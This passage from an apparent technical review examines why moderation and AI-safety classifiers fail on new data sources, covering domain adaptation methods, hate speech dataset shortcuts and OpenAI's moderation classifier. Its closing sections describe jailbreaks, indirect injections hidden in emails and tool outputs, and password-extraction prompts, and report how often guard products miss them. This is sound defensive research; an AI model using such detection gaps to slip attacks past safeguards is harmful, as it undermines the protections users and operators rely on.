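where μ is the step size. With a plus sign in the bracket, this would be ordinary training on two tasks, and the features would get better at revealing the domain. Ganin and colleagues flip the sign with a "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the domain classifier. It passes the features through unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the correction by −1 on the way back. Nothing in L_d refers to the target's labels, so features that hide the domain perfectly may still indicate the wrong class there.

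Ganin and colleagues tested the method on the Amazon reviews, using a network with one hidden layer, 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews for each of the 12 pairs of categories. To choose λ without target labels, they used the trained classifier to label target reviews, trained a second classifier on those predicted labels, and checked how well it recovered the true labels of held-out source reviews.

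Averaged over the 12 pairs, the network's accuracy was 76.3% with the domain classifier and 76.1% without it, a tiny gain. Ganin and colleagues nevertheless put the probability that their method is significantly better at 87%. The method did much better on images. When they trained on computer-generated digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, it closed almost 80% of the gap to a network trained on labelled photographs.

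Another use of the unlabelled reviews helped far more. A denoising autoencoder corrupts the features of each review at random and learns to restore them, so it must learn which words tend to occur together. When Ganin and colleagues fed the output of an existing autoencoder of this type to their plain network, average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.3%. Adding the domain classifier raised it to 81.3%.

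Ganin and colleagues also measured how easily a linear classifier could use the features to tell two product categories apart. Domain-adversarial training made this harder, as intended. But the autoencoder's features made it easier than the raw words did, even though they transferred much better than the raw words. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory behind their method. Good transfer evidently does not require making the domains hard to tell apart.

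### The Wasserstein version

A domain classifier is least useful for adaptation when the domains differ most. With the usual loss, the gradient passed back to the features is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct domain. If p is 0.999, the gradient is a thousandth of its full size, and the features hardly change.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced the domain classifier with a "domain critic", a small network that assigns each text a number instead of a probability. Training the critic makes its average output on source texts exceed its average on target texts by as much as possible:

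W = max over f_w of { average of f_w(f(x)) over source texts − average of f_w(f(x)) over target texts }

The maximum is over functions whose slope never exceeds 1, since otherwise the critic could increase the difference without bound. W is then the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source features would have to move for their distribution to match that of the target features. If the two groups of features lie 10 units apart, W is 10, and moving one group a unit closer reduces it to 9, so the correction is just as strong when the groups are far apart as when they are close. Shen and colleagues enforce the limit by penalising the critic when its slope departs from 1, and train the critic for five steps before each step of the feature extractor.

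On the same 12 pairs of Amazon categories, they report average accuracies of 77.8% without adaptation, 80.7% with the domain classifier and 82.4% with the critic. CORAL, a much simpler method that has no second network and only makes the features vary together in the same way in both domains, reached 82.2%. The critic clearly beat the domain classifier, but most of its gain could be had with a simpler method.

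Domain-adversarial training gained 2.9 points in Shen and colleagues' test and 0.2 in Ganin and colleagues' test. The setups differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the different gains is how each team chose its settings. Shen and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for every method and reported the best result. If they chose it by its score on the target reviews, they used labels that the owner of a new forum would not have.

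### Do pretrained networks still need this?

The networks in those tests started from random parameters. A pretrained network such as RoBERTa may already have learned much of what adaptation would teach it. *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020) tested this with DistilBERT, a small pretrained network, by training it on three Amazon categories and testing it on the fourth. DistilBERT averaged 89.5% without adaptation, 89.6% with a domain classifier attached to its third layer, and 89.3% with one attached to its sixth.

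Wright and Augenstein repeated the test on tweets about five news events, with the task of recognising rumours. The F1 score fell slightly, from 62.3 to 61.7 or 61.4. The domain classifier made the features harder to tell apart by domain, as intended, but this made no useful difference to accuracy. If anything, the test favoured the method, because the unlabelled texts used for adaptation were the same ones it then had to classify. Wright and Augenstein suggest that large pretrained networks are already fairly robust to a change of domain. That is plausible for product reviews, but an F1 score of 62 on rumours leaves plenty of room for improvement.

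### Continued pretraining on target text

Pretraining usually means hiding some of the words in a text and training the network to predict them from the rest. Continued pretraining does more of this on text from the target domain before the network learns to classify. The idea is similar to that of a denoising autoencoder. By predicting missing words in a forum's comments, a network learns how that forum uses its own insults without labelled examples.

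In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining RoBERTa on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, then trained and tested it on two classification tasks in each domain. The gain depended on how unfamiliar the domain was and how many labelled examples there were. On classifying why scientific papers cite each other, with 1,688 labelled examples, macro-F1 rose from 63.0 to 75.4 (the test set had only 139 examples, and scores varied a lot between runs). On film reviews, with 20,000 labelled examples, it rose from 95.0 to 95.4. On a large news task it did not change.

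Extra pretraining on text from an unrelated domain usually made the classifier worse. Pretraining only on the task's own training texts, without their labels, took less compute and sometimes beat pretraining on gigabytes of text from the wider domain.

Researchers have also adapted the pretrained network BERT for content moderation. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) describes HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on 43 million tokens (words and pieces of words) from Reddit communities banned for hateful or abusive content. HateBERT outperformed ordinary BERT on three abuse datasets.

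Gururangan and colleagues measured all their gains after training the classifier on labelled examples of the target task. Their results show that continued pretraining makes target labels go further, which is a different question from whether it can replace them. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, provide a more direct test. They trained BERT on one hate speech dataset and tested it on another, for all six pairings of three datasets called HatEval, Dynamic and Waseem. The adaptation methods could use the target's unlabelled training text. The macro-F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, are averages over five runs:

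| Source → target | No adaptation | Continued pretraining | Domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Dynamic | 53.2 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Dynamic → HatEval | 63.3 | 66.2 | 53.9 |
| HatEval → Waseem | 67.5 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 52.6 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| Dynamic → Waseem | 60.3 | 61.4 | 48.3 |
| Waseem → Dynamic | 46.7 | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 58.1 | 55.2 |

Continued pretraining helped in four pairings and hurt in the two that used Waseem as the source, for an average gain of less than a point. The domain-adversarial method gained 6 points in one pairing but lost 9 and 12 in others. A modern version of structural correspondence learning, which trains BERT to predict pivot words, averaged 53.8, which was worse than no adaptation.

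These scores probably overstate what the owner of a new forum would get, because Bose and colleagues used about 1,000 labelled target examples to choose the best version of each model. Their own method also uses those labels to find words that push the classifier towards wrong answers on the target examples, then makes the classifier rely less on those words. Combined with continued pretraining, it averaged up to 60.8.

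### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the most informative case, a classifier OpenAI built to screen real traffic into and out of its language models. The classifier started from a pretrained GPT model and scores text separately for eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, harassment, self-harm, and severe forms of the first three.

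Classifiers trained on public research datasets, the obvious source of labels, did badly on the text that OpenAI's customers were sending in production. Markov and colleagues suspect this was because the texts differed. Public examples are mostly short and often come from Wikipedia or Twitter, while customers' texts were usually much longer and often contained instructions followed by worked examples.

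The definitions of the classes also differed. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service. OpenAI's classifier scored higher in all four categories they could compare on a test set labelled using OpenAI's definitions. Perspective scored higher on four of the five kinds of comment in Jigsaw's own dataset, even though OpenAI's classifier had trained on half of Jigsaw's training data. Some of these comparisons rest on approximate matches between categories. The move from public data to production traffic combined a shift in the texts with a conditional shift.

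To make public labels more useful, Markov and colleagues added a domain critic like that of Shen and colleagues and trained it with 100,000 unlabelled production texts. The network minimises the classification penalty plus 0.01 times the gap between the critic's average outputs on the two domains. They limited the critic's slope by keeping its parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, a cruder method than penalising the slope. They report that the critic trained more stably than a domain classifier.

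They tested the critic with three training sets, which match three stages of the project. The first contained about 90,000 public examples, some from research datasets and some from web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples. Many of these came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people and harmless if it was an object such as a blanket. The third also added 60,000 labelled production texts. The AUPRC scores are averages over three runs, measured on production traffic:

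| Category | Public | Public + critic | Synthetic added | Synthetic added + critic | Production labels added | Production labels added + critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
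| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Average | 0.385 | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.533 | 0.713 | 0.728 |

With only public labels, the critic improved every category. It raised AUPRC from 0.063 to 0.281 for self-harm and from 0.417 to 0.491 for hate. These gains are large for a method that needs no new labels, and much larger than any in the tests on product reviews. One reason may be that the classifier had more room to improve. It was close to useless for self-harm before adaptation, while review classifiers already classified about four in five reviews correctly.

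The gains from adaptation shrank as the training data improved. When the training data included synthetic examples, the critic lowered the score for hate from 0.551 to 0.476. Template sentences may look so unlike production traffic that removing the difference also removed what the network had learned from them. With the critic, synthetic examples barely changed the average score (0.532 without them and 0.533 with them), though they helped a lot without it.

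Once the training set included labelled production texts, the critic raised the self-harm score only from 0.621 to 0.632 and slightly lowered the scores for hate, violence and sexual content. Markov and colleagues suspect that the network could not learn features that worked very well for both public data and production traffic. If so, a team with plenty of labelled target data may lose accuracy by using features that must also suit the source data.

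The 60,000 labelled production texts improved scores more than the critic did. Without the critic, they raised the score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621 and for hate from 0.551 to 0.843. Averaged over the eight categories, the production labels added 0.255, while the critic added at most 0.147, and 0.015 when the production labels were already in use. The exception was graphic violence, where the critic with public and synthetic data scored higher (0.507) than production labels without the critic (0.443).

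Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The production validation set had about 5,500 texts, and a random sample of that size would contain only a handful of self-harm examples, given how rare they are in the traffic. The gap between 0.621 and 0.632 could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from 0.086 to 0.621, especially since production labels raised the score in every category.

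### Finding the texts worth labelling

If target labels are worth so much, the practical problem is how to get them cheaply. Labelling random production texts is wasteful because so few are harmful. By Markov and colleagues' count, about 0.04% of user prompts involved self-harm. They used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the texts that people will label next. Their version draws on three pools:

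- a random sample, which keeps some of the data representative of the traffic
- texts that score above a threshold in some category and are therefore probably harmful
- texts with scores near 0.5, about which the classifier is least certain

To test the strategy, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 production texts with it, picked about 2,000 for labelling and added these to the training set. They then repeated the procedure with texts picked at random.

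About 40% of the texts selected by active learning were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of randomly sampled texts. For self-harm, the share was 1.85% with active learning and 0.09% with random sampling. At those rates, the 6,000 labels from three rounds would include about 110 examples of self-harm with active learning and about five with random sampling. AUPRC also improved more with active learning in every category.

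Active learning is best at finding texts similar to those the classifier already scores as possibly harmful, and it helps least with the classifier's confident errors. If a threat is worded so unfamiliarly that it scores 0.02, it can enter the training set only through the random pool, where harmful texts of any kind are rare.

Labels also have to be correct. Markov and colleagues report that vague instructions led annotators to rely on their own judgement, which made the labels inconsistent. They held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and rewrote the instructions after each session with clearer definitions and more examples. To catch remaining errors, they split the training set in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to check the labels in the other half. They then audited a sample of the texts whose labels differed from the classifier's predictions. If more than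 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled every text with such a mismatch.

### Transferring a written definition

Once annotators have a detailed written policy, the forum's owner can also give it to a large language model with a comment and ask whether the comment breaks the policy. The model's probability for "yes" can serve as a score. This method needs no labelled source comments, and the owner can change what counts as abuse by editing the policy instead of relabelling thousands of comments.

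Prompting changes what has to stay the same between domains. The previous methods carry over p(y | f(x)), an association learned from one forum's labels. A prompted model estimates p(y | x, d), where d is the written definition, which the owner carries from one forum to the other. One sentence in the definition can cover quoted insults, which mislead a filter that relies on word-class associations. OpenAI's definitions, for example, exempt hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them.

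The approach still relies on associations, which now come from the model's pretraining. If a forum coins an insult the model has never encountered, a definition of abuse will not explain what the word means. A written definition also leaves some cases unsettled. Markov and colleagues cite a study of hate speech labels in which the study's author, amateurs and experts agreed only 14% of the time. A model given a similarly vague policy faces the same borderline cases and may not decide them as the forum's moderators would.

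OpenAI's project offers some indirect evidence. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones. They labelled many of these by what the prompt had requested, so if it asked for harmful text, the result counted as harmful. Adding the synthetic examples made the classifier worse. However, writing examples on request differs from judging real ones, and GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so a prompted classifier might do much better today.

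More recent results do not suggest that larger pretrained models have solved the transfer problem for trained classifiers. In 2026, Fomin and Ren and colleagues each reported losses on new sources with classifiers built on pretrained networks. Neither result settles how a prompted model would compare with one trained on 60,000 production labels. To choose between them, the owner of a new forum will have to label some of the forum's comments and test both.

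## Why do content classifiers fail on new sources and new phrasings?

A filter trained on one forum learns the patterns that separate abusive from acceptable comments there. Some of these patterns apply to abuse in general, while others are shortcuts that exist only because of who posted on that forum or how the comments were collected. Most research on why filters fail on other sources concerns hate speech, meaning attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or sex. Researchers have found several causes, and more than one is usually involved when a filter is moved to a new source.

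### Words that stand in for the class

One of the most studied hate speech datasets is Waseem and Hovy's 2016 collection of tweets. Many of its sexist tweets are about women commentating on football. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, Sarwar and Murdock (2021) report that Wiegand and colleagues found neutral words such as "football" and "commentator" to be especially frequent in the abusive tweets. A filter trained on this dataset may therefore flag an ordinary remark about a match.

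The names of social groups can cause more errors. Hateful posts often name the group they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as evidence of hate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless, so its flags gave moderators almost no information about which texts were hateful.

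Functional tests check for such failures directly. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, groups its test cases by the ability they require. Some cases are counter-speech, which often repeats hateful language to object to it. Others contain negated insults, or slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. A filter that mainly reacts to single words will fail on whole groups of these cases, which an overall accuracy figure can hide. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary of the HateCheck results, research models had trouble with counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, while Jigsaw's Perspective service had fewer problems but still struggled with both, and with negation. In the 2024 audit, commercial services still flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs.

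### Datasets gathered by keyword

Many of these shortcuts come from how people build datasets. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) puts the share of hateful tweets below 3%. At a rate of 1%, a team would have to label 100,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. Most teams have instead searched for slurs and other likely keywords, or collected posts from accounts known for hate, and labelled the results. Hateful posts without the chosen keywords are largely missing from these datasets.

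A keyword search also brings in a lot of swearing that doesn't attack any group. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three datasets and finds that the more a dataset depends on keywords, the smaller its "abusive" class is relative to its "offensive" class.

When data is collected from particular accounts, one person may have written most of the examples in a category. In Waseem's data, 491 users wrote all the sexist tweets and eight wrote all the racist ones, and one user wrote 90% of the racist tweets, according to counts by Arango and colleagues that Sarwar and Murdock report. A filter can do well on a random test split of this data by recognising how that person writes.

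Sarwar and Murdock trained the same neural network on four sets of tweets and tested each version on HatEval, a dataset of tweets about women and immigrants, 42% of which are hateful. The Davidson dataset was collected with a list of offensive keywords.

| Training tweets | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 0.583 | 65% | 31% |
| Davidson | 0.566 | 66% | 17% |
| Waseem with fewer tweets per prolific user, plus hateful tweets from Davidson | 0.605 | 53% | 68% |
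| All of Waseem, plus hateful tweets from Davidson | 0.645 | 66% | 49% |

The network trained only on Waseem missed more than two-thirds of the hateful tweets in HatEval. An AUPRC of 0.583 is modest, since a random ranking would score about 0.42. Adding hateful tweets from a second source helped more than any other change. Limiting the number of tweets from prolific users raised recall but lowered precision, and gave a lower AUPRC than keeping all their tweets. Sarwar and Murdock conclude that the shortage of varied hateful examples is a bigger problem than the dominance of a few users.

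### Different definitions of the class

Two datasets may use the same label for different things. *PersonaHate* (2026) tests classifiers on four benchmarks with three kinds of labelling. Two of the benchmarks separate hate from offensive language, a third uses the labels "hate", "offensive" and "normal", and the fourth rates severity. Anyone who tests a classifier across such datasets has to decide which labels correspond, and that decision will cause some of the measured error.

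Commercial services have the same problem. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of reader comments in German newspapers, notes that some categories in OpenAI's moderation service, such as self-harm and graphic violence, fall outside the study's definition of hate speech.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that hate speech classifiers often mistake offensive tweets for hateful ones. Annotators labeled random tweets in eight languages, and from four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language. Among the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country scored as most hateful, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. Because swearing is so much more common than hate, a model that has learned to associate the two will often make this mistake.

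Perspective did better than publicly available classifiers on most of the samples, but on Nigerian tweets it had an AUPRC of 0.086, against 0.309 for a classifier made for Nigeria. A match between definitions may also explain this gap, since the annotators' guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train the Nigerian classifier. Familiarity with Nigerian English probably helped as well, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

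### Hostility without hostile words

Implicit hate uses stereotypes, sarcasm or metaphor and may contain no slur or group name, so associations between words and classes offer little help in detecting it. Hartmann and colleagues compared the services on Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments with mostly explicit hate, and on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate. Each dataset was half hateful and half harmless.

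| Service | Hateful texts missed, Civil Comments | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen | AUC, Civil Comments | AUC, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 51.9% | 0.974 | 0.792 |
| Google | 1.8% | 35.5% | 0.674 | 0.650 |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% | 0.817 | 0.670 |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 33.2% | 0.869 | 0.872 |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 75.4% | 0.972 | 0.829 |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate. ToxiGen's machine-written sentences might be unusually hard, but the services also missed 22% to 55% of hateful texts in SBIC, a collection of implicit hate from real posts. Google's miss rate on Civil Comments was low because it flagged so many comments, including 58% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts, so the 33.2% miss rate may be an error.

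The AUC columns show two kinds of failure. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen while flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones, so its threshold was far too high for this kind of text. Its AUC was 0.829, so a lower threshold would catch many of the texts it missed. But its AUC also fell by 14 points, and changing the threshold cannot reverse that drop. OpenAI's AUC was the same on both datasets, which suggests that its problems on ToxiGen came almost entirely from its threshold.

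Larger pretrained models should be better at recognising an insult from its meaning, and *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that they transferred better between datasets of implicit hate. The paper also gives an example of how testing on the training source can mislead. When only a final linear layer was added and trained, a large model scored less than 2 points lower than when the whole model was trained, if the test texts came from the training dataset, but up to 7 points lower on other datasets.

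### Language that changes

Even a filter used on only one forum will have to classify new kinds of text, because topics and word meanings change. The most frequent term in Waseem's dataset is the hashtag of a television cooking contest whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. Once people stop talking about the show, the hashtag no longer helps a filter that relies on it. The filter also has no weight for new insults. Old words that become insults are a worse problem, because the filter gives them the wrong weight.

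*HALTT* (2026), which builds a lexicon of hateful terms spanning more than a century, reports that studies from 2020 and 2022 consistently found that hate speech classifiers performed much worse on text written long before or after their training data. This problem is still hard to measure in newer language models. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models in two experiments on changing hate speech and found that results on static benchmarks did not match results on time-sensitive tests. A good score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can classify current hate speech.

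Continued pretraining on recent text can teach a network new vocabulary with little compute. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, report that continued pretraining on crawled web pages raised macro-F1 by about 3% on average over sixteen benchmarks, and by more where labelled data was scarce. This is encouraging, but they tested the effect of more text rather than more recent text.

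### A random day of tweets

The tweets Tonneau and colleagues collected combine most of these causes. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, and three people labelled each one. Only 0.7% were hateful on average. The models they tested had an average AUPRC of 0.094 on these tweets, compared with 0.40 on existing academic datasets and 0.872 on HateCheck.

AUPRC drops when the hateful class is rarer, even if the classifier recognises hate equally well, so this fall does not measure a loss of ability to recognise hate. If a filter catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 92% of its flags are correct on HatEval but only 10% on this random sample. This change in how common the class is, called label shift, can produce a drop of this size on its own. The cause matters to anyone deciding what to repair, but not to a moderator, since most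 of the flags are wrong either way.

Other evidence suggests that rarity is only part of the explanation. Hateful tweets made up 0.3% of both the Nigerian and the Indonesian samples, yet the best AUPRC was 0.309 for Nigeria and 0.111 for Indonesian. Tonneau and colleagues also compared the groups that hate speech datasets cover with the groups that people attacked that day. The best model tended to perform better in languages and countries where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while performance wasn't significantly related to the amount of labelled data. Political hate was the most common kind that the datasets neglected. The correlation is only suggestive, because it covers just twelve languages and countries, and the Kenyan sample had only 31 hateful tweets.

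Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the public models they tested, which date from August 2024 or earlier, are unfit to remove posts without human review. Catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English. If people reviewed 1%, they would find only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages.

### Penalising the source's own words

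If some words mislead because they are peculiar to the source, a programmer can try to find them and make the classifier rely on them less. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, do this without target labels for finding the words, unlike their method described earlier:

1. Train a logistic regression on word counts to tell source texts from unlabelled target texts. The words with the largest weights for "source" are candidates.
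2. Continue pretraining BERT on the unlabelled target text, then train it on the labelled source text.
3. After each pass through the training data, compute an attribution score for every word, which estimates how much the word contributed to BERT's predictions. Keep the candidates that also score highly for one of the classes.
4. During the next pass, minimise L = L′ + λ · Σ φ(t)², where L′ is the usual classification penalty, φ(t) is the attribution score of a kept word t, and λ sets the strength of the second term.

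The method removes a word only if it influences the predictions and is more common in the source than in the target. It can therefore keep "football" if the word has no influence on the predictions, or a slur if it is just as common in the target. With Waseem as the source and HatEval as the target, the method picked out "sports", "football", "gaming" and "commentary", much the same words that Wiegand and colleagues had linked to the abusive tweets.

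Over the six pairings of HatEval, Waseem and Dynamic, average macro-F1 rose from 58.1 with continued pretraining alone to 60.5. Every pairing improved, by 0.2 to 5.3 points, and four of the six gains were statistically significant. A fixed list of identity terms and other words compiled by earlier researchers did nearly as well on average (59.9), but only because of its result on a single pairing. These gains are small compared with the losses from changing datasets, and as in Bose and colleagues' other tests, choosing the settings required some labelled target examples.

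### Writing new examples for the target

Sarwar and Murdock took the opposite approach and added words from the target text. They trained a tagger to mark the offensive terms and group names in hateful source sentences. They ran it on unlabelled target text to list the terms used there, and on 800,000 negative but generic tweets to find places where such terms could go. Then they picked the generic tweets most similar to the target text and filled the gaps with terms from the list. In their harmless example, a complaint that Sundays are dull becomes a complaint that bananas are yucky. They labelled 10,000 sentences with at least two gaps as hateful and 10,000 with at most one as harmless, on the theory that hate needs both an insult and someone to aim it at.

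The largest reported gains are relative increases of 42% in AUPRC and 278% in recall, both on a dataset that mixes English with Hindi. On HatEval, the AUPRC of a word-based network rose from 0.605 to 0.653, with higher precision and slightly lower recall. On posts from a white supremacist forum, the AUPRC of a character-based network fell from 0.174 to 0.167.

The method did worse when Bose and colleagues tried it with BERT on their six pairings. Average macro-F1 fell from 58.1 to 55.4, and they found that many of the generated sentences made no sense. Sarwar and Murdock had themselves warned that the templates would do poorly on implicit hate, which is common in Waseem's dataset.

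Language models can now write far more fluent examples. A classifier trained on *PersonaHate*'s generated posts reached an F1 score of 89.8% on one benchmark but 70.9% on another, so performance still depended a good deal on the test set. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trains a language model on instructions built from many existing hate speech datasets with different labels. It reports that the model matches and often beats the best specialised classifiers and has some ability to handle new tasks. However, it still describes progress towards models that work on unseen domains as limited.

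### Holding out whole datasets of malicious prompts

Classifiers that protect AI systems have had less time to accumulate bad datasets, but they have the same problem. The fullest evidence comes from Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests on 18 datasets, whose main result came up earlier. The prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect injections, which are instructions planted in an email or other document that an AI agent reads. Fomin ran the test on classifiers built from four language models, with these results:

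| Language model | AUC, random splits | AUC, held-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four classifiers look equally good on random splits, but they differ clearly on the held-out test. The held-out averages also mask large differences between collections. The Llama classifier caught 91% of the prompts in one held-out collection of harmful requests and 43% in another. On a collection of injections hidden in the output of software tools, it caught 98.9%, while the smallest Qwen classifier caught none. An organisation could not have predicted either of these last two results from the random-split scores or from the other model's result.

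To find out which features fail to transfer, Fomin needed features that people can interpret. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept. He trained a classifier on these features, retrained it with each dataset removed in turn, and computed the retention of each feature j:

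rⱼ = min over i of ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on every dataset, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing. Suppose a feature's weight is 0.80 with every dataset included, 0.76 without the first, 0.84 without the second and 0.04 without the third. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.05, so the feature's retention is 0.05. Nearly all of its apparent connection with malicious prompts came from the third dataset.

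This directly tests the stability assumption for each feature. If a feature indicates malicious intent wherever it occurs, its weight should hardly depend on which datasets supplied the examples. A low retention means the association changed when the sources changed, and a negative ratio means it reversed. The test needs no labels from the setting where the classifier will be deployed.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Llama's share ranges from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

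Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about equally often on malicious and harmless prompts, so they mainly helped the classifier recognise datasets, for example by their formatting. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they would have looked like good evidence in a simple check. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed a single dataset.

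A useful feature can still have low retention. Six of the shortcuts depended on the collection of password-extraction attempts, which supplied almost all the examples of that attack. A feature that correctly recognises such attempts would also lose its weight when those examples were removed from training. Weights can also shift between features that carry similar information, without any change in how well each one indicates the class. High retention across 18 public datasets does not guarantee that a feature will work on text unlike any of them.

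### Why the usual fixes failed

Fomin tried seven ways of closing the gap, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Fix | Change in overall held-out performance, in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
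| Balancing the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these methods came close to recovering the 8 points or more that the classifiers lost on held-out datasets. Domain-adversarial training also gave unstable results, gaining 13 points on one dataset and losing 9 on another. Fomin did not search all possible settings, so better ones may exist.

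Some of the cues that identify a dataset are also cues that identify an attack. If the two kinds were separate, removing the directions that identify datasets should not have lowered accuracy. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection of injections but lowered it by 34 on another, for a net loss (second row of the table). Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Fomin also measured the overlap directly and found that 9.2% of the classifier's weight vector lay in the directions that identify datasets, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. This overlap is plausible because the format of an email identifies a prompt's source and is also a real sign that the prompt might contain an indirect injection.

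Setting shortcut features to zero fails for a different reason. Other features carry much the same information, so disabling Llama's 14 shortcuts made little difference.

Products built to guard AI systems also missed many attacks in the same set of prompts. Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97% of direct harmful requests but only 27% of indirect injections and 29% of jailbreaks. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught every password-extraction attempt but only 37% of the indirect injections. These products target different kinds of attack, so the results reflect what each was designed to catch as much as how well it transfers.

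Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge prompts, a version of the prompted classifier discussed in the previous section. It caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the wording of the instructions. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, but the result suggests that a written definition needs testing on labelled target text, just as a trained classifier does.

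### Other held-out tests from 2026

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, held out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn, using nine language models. Their benchmarks all concern unsafe prompts or conversations and resemble one another more than Fomin's datasets do. They compared several ways of turning a model's activations into a score:

| Method | AUC, benchmarks seen in training | Mean AUC, held-out benchmarks |
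|---|---|---|
| Fitted boundary in the best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Fitted boundaries in all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Class averages in all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The single-layer classifier, which is closest to Fomin's, lost about 10 points. Part of the drop may arise because the first column pools all seven benchmarks, while the second scores each one separately. Recognising which benchmark an example comes from can therefore raise a classifier's score only in the first column.

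The method in the third row averages the activations of safe training prompts and of unsafe ones, then scores a new prompt by where its activations lie along the line between the two averages. On familiar benchmarks, it was clearly worse than methods that fit a boundary to best separate the two classes, but it did equally well on held-out benchmarks.

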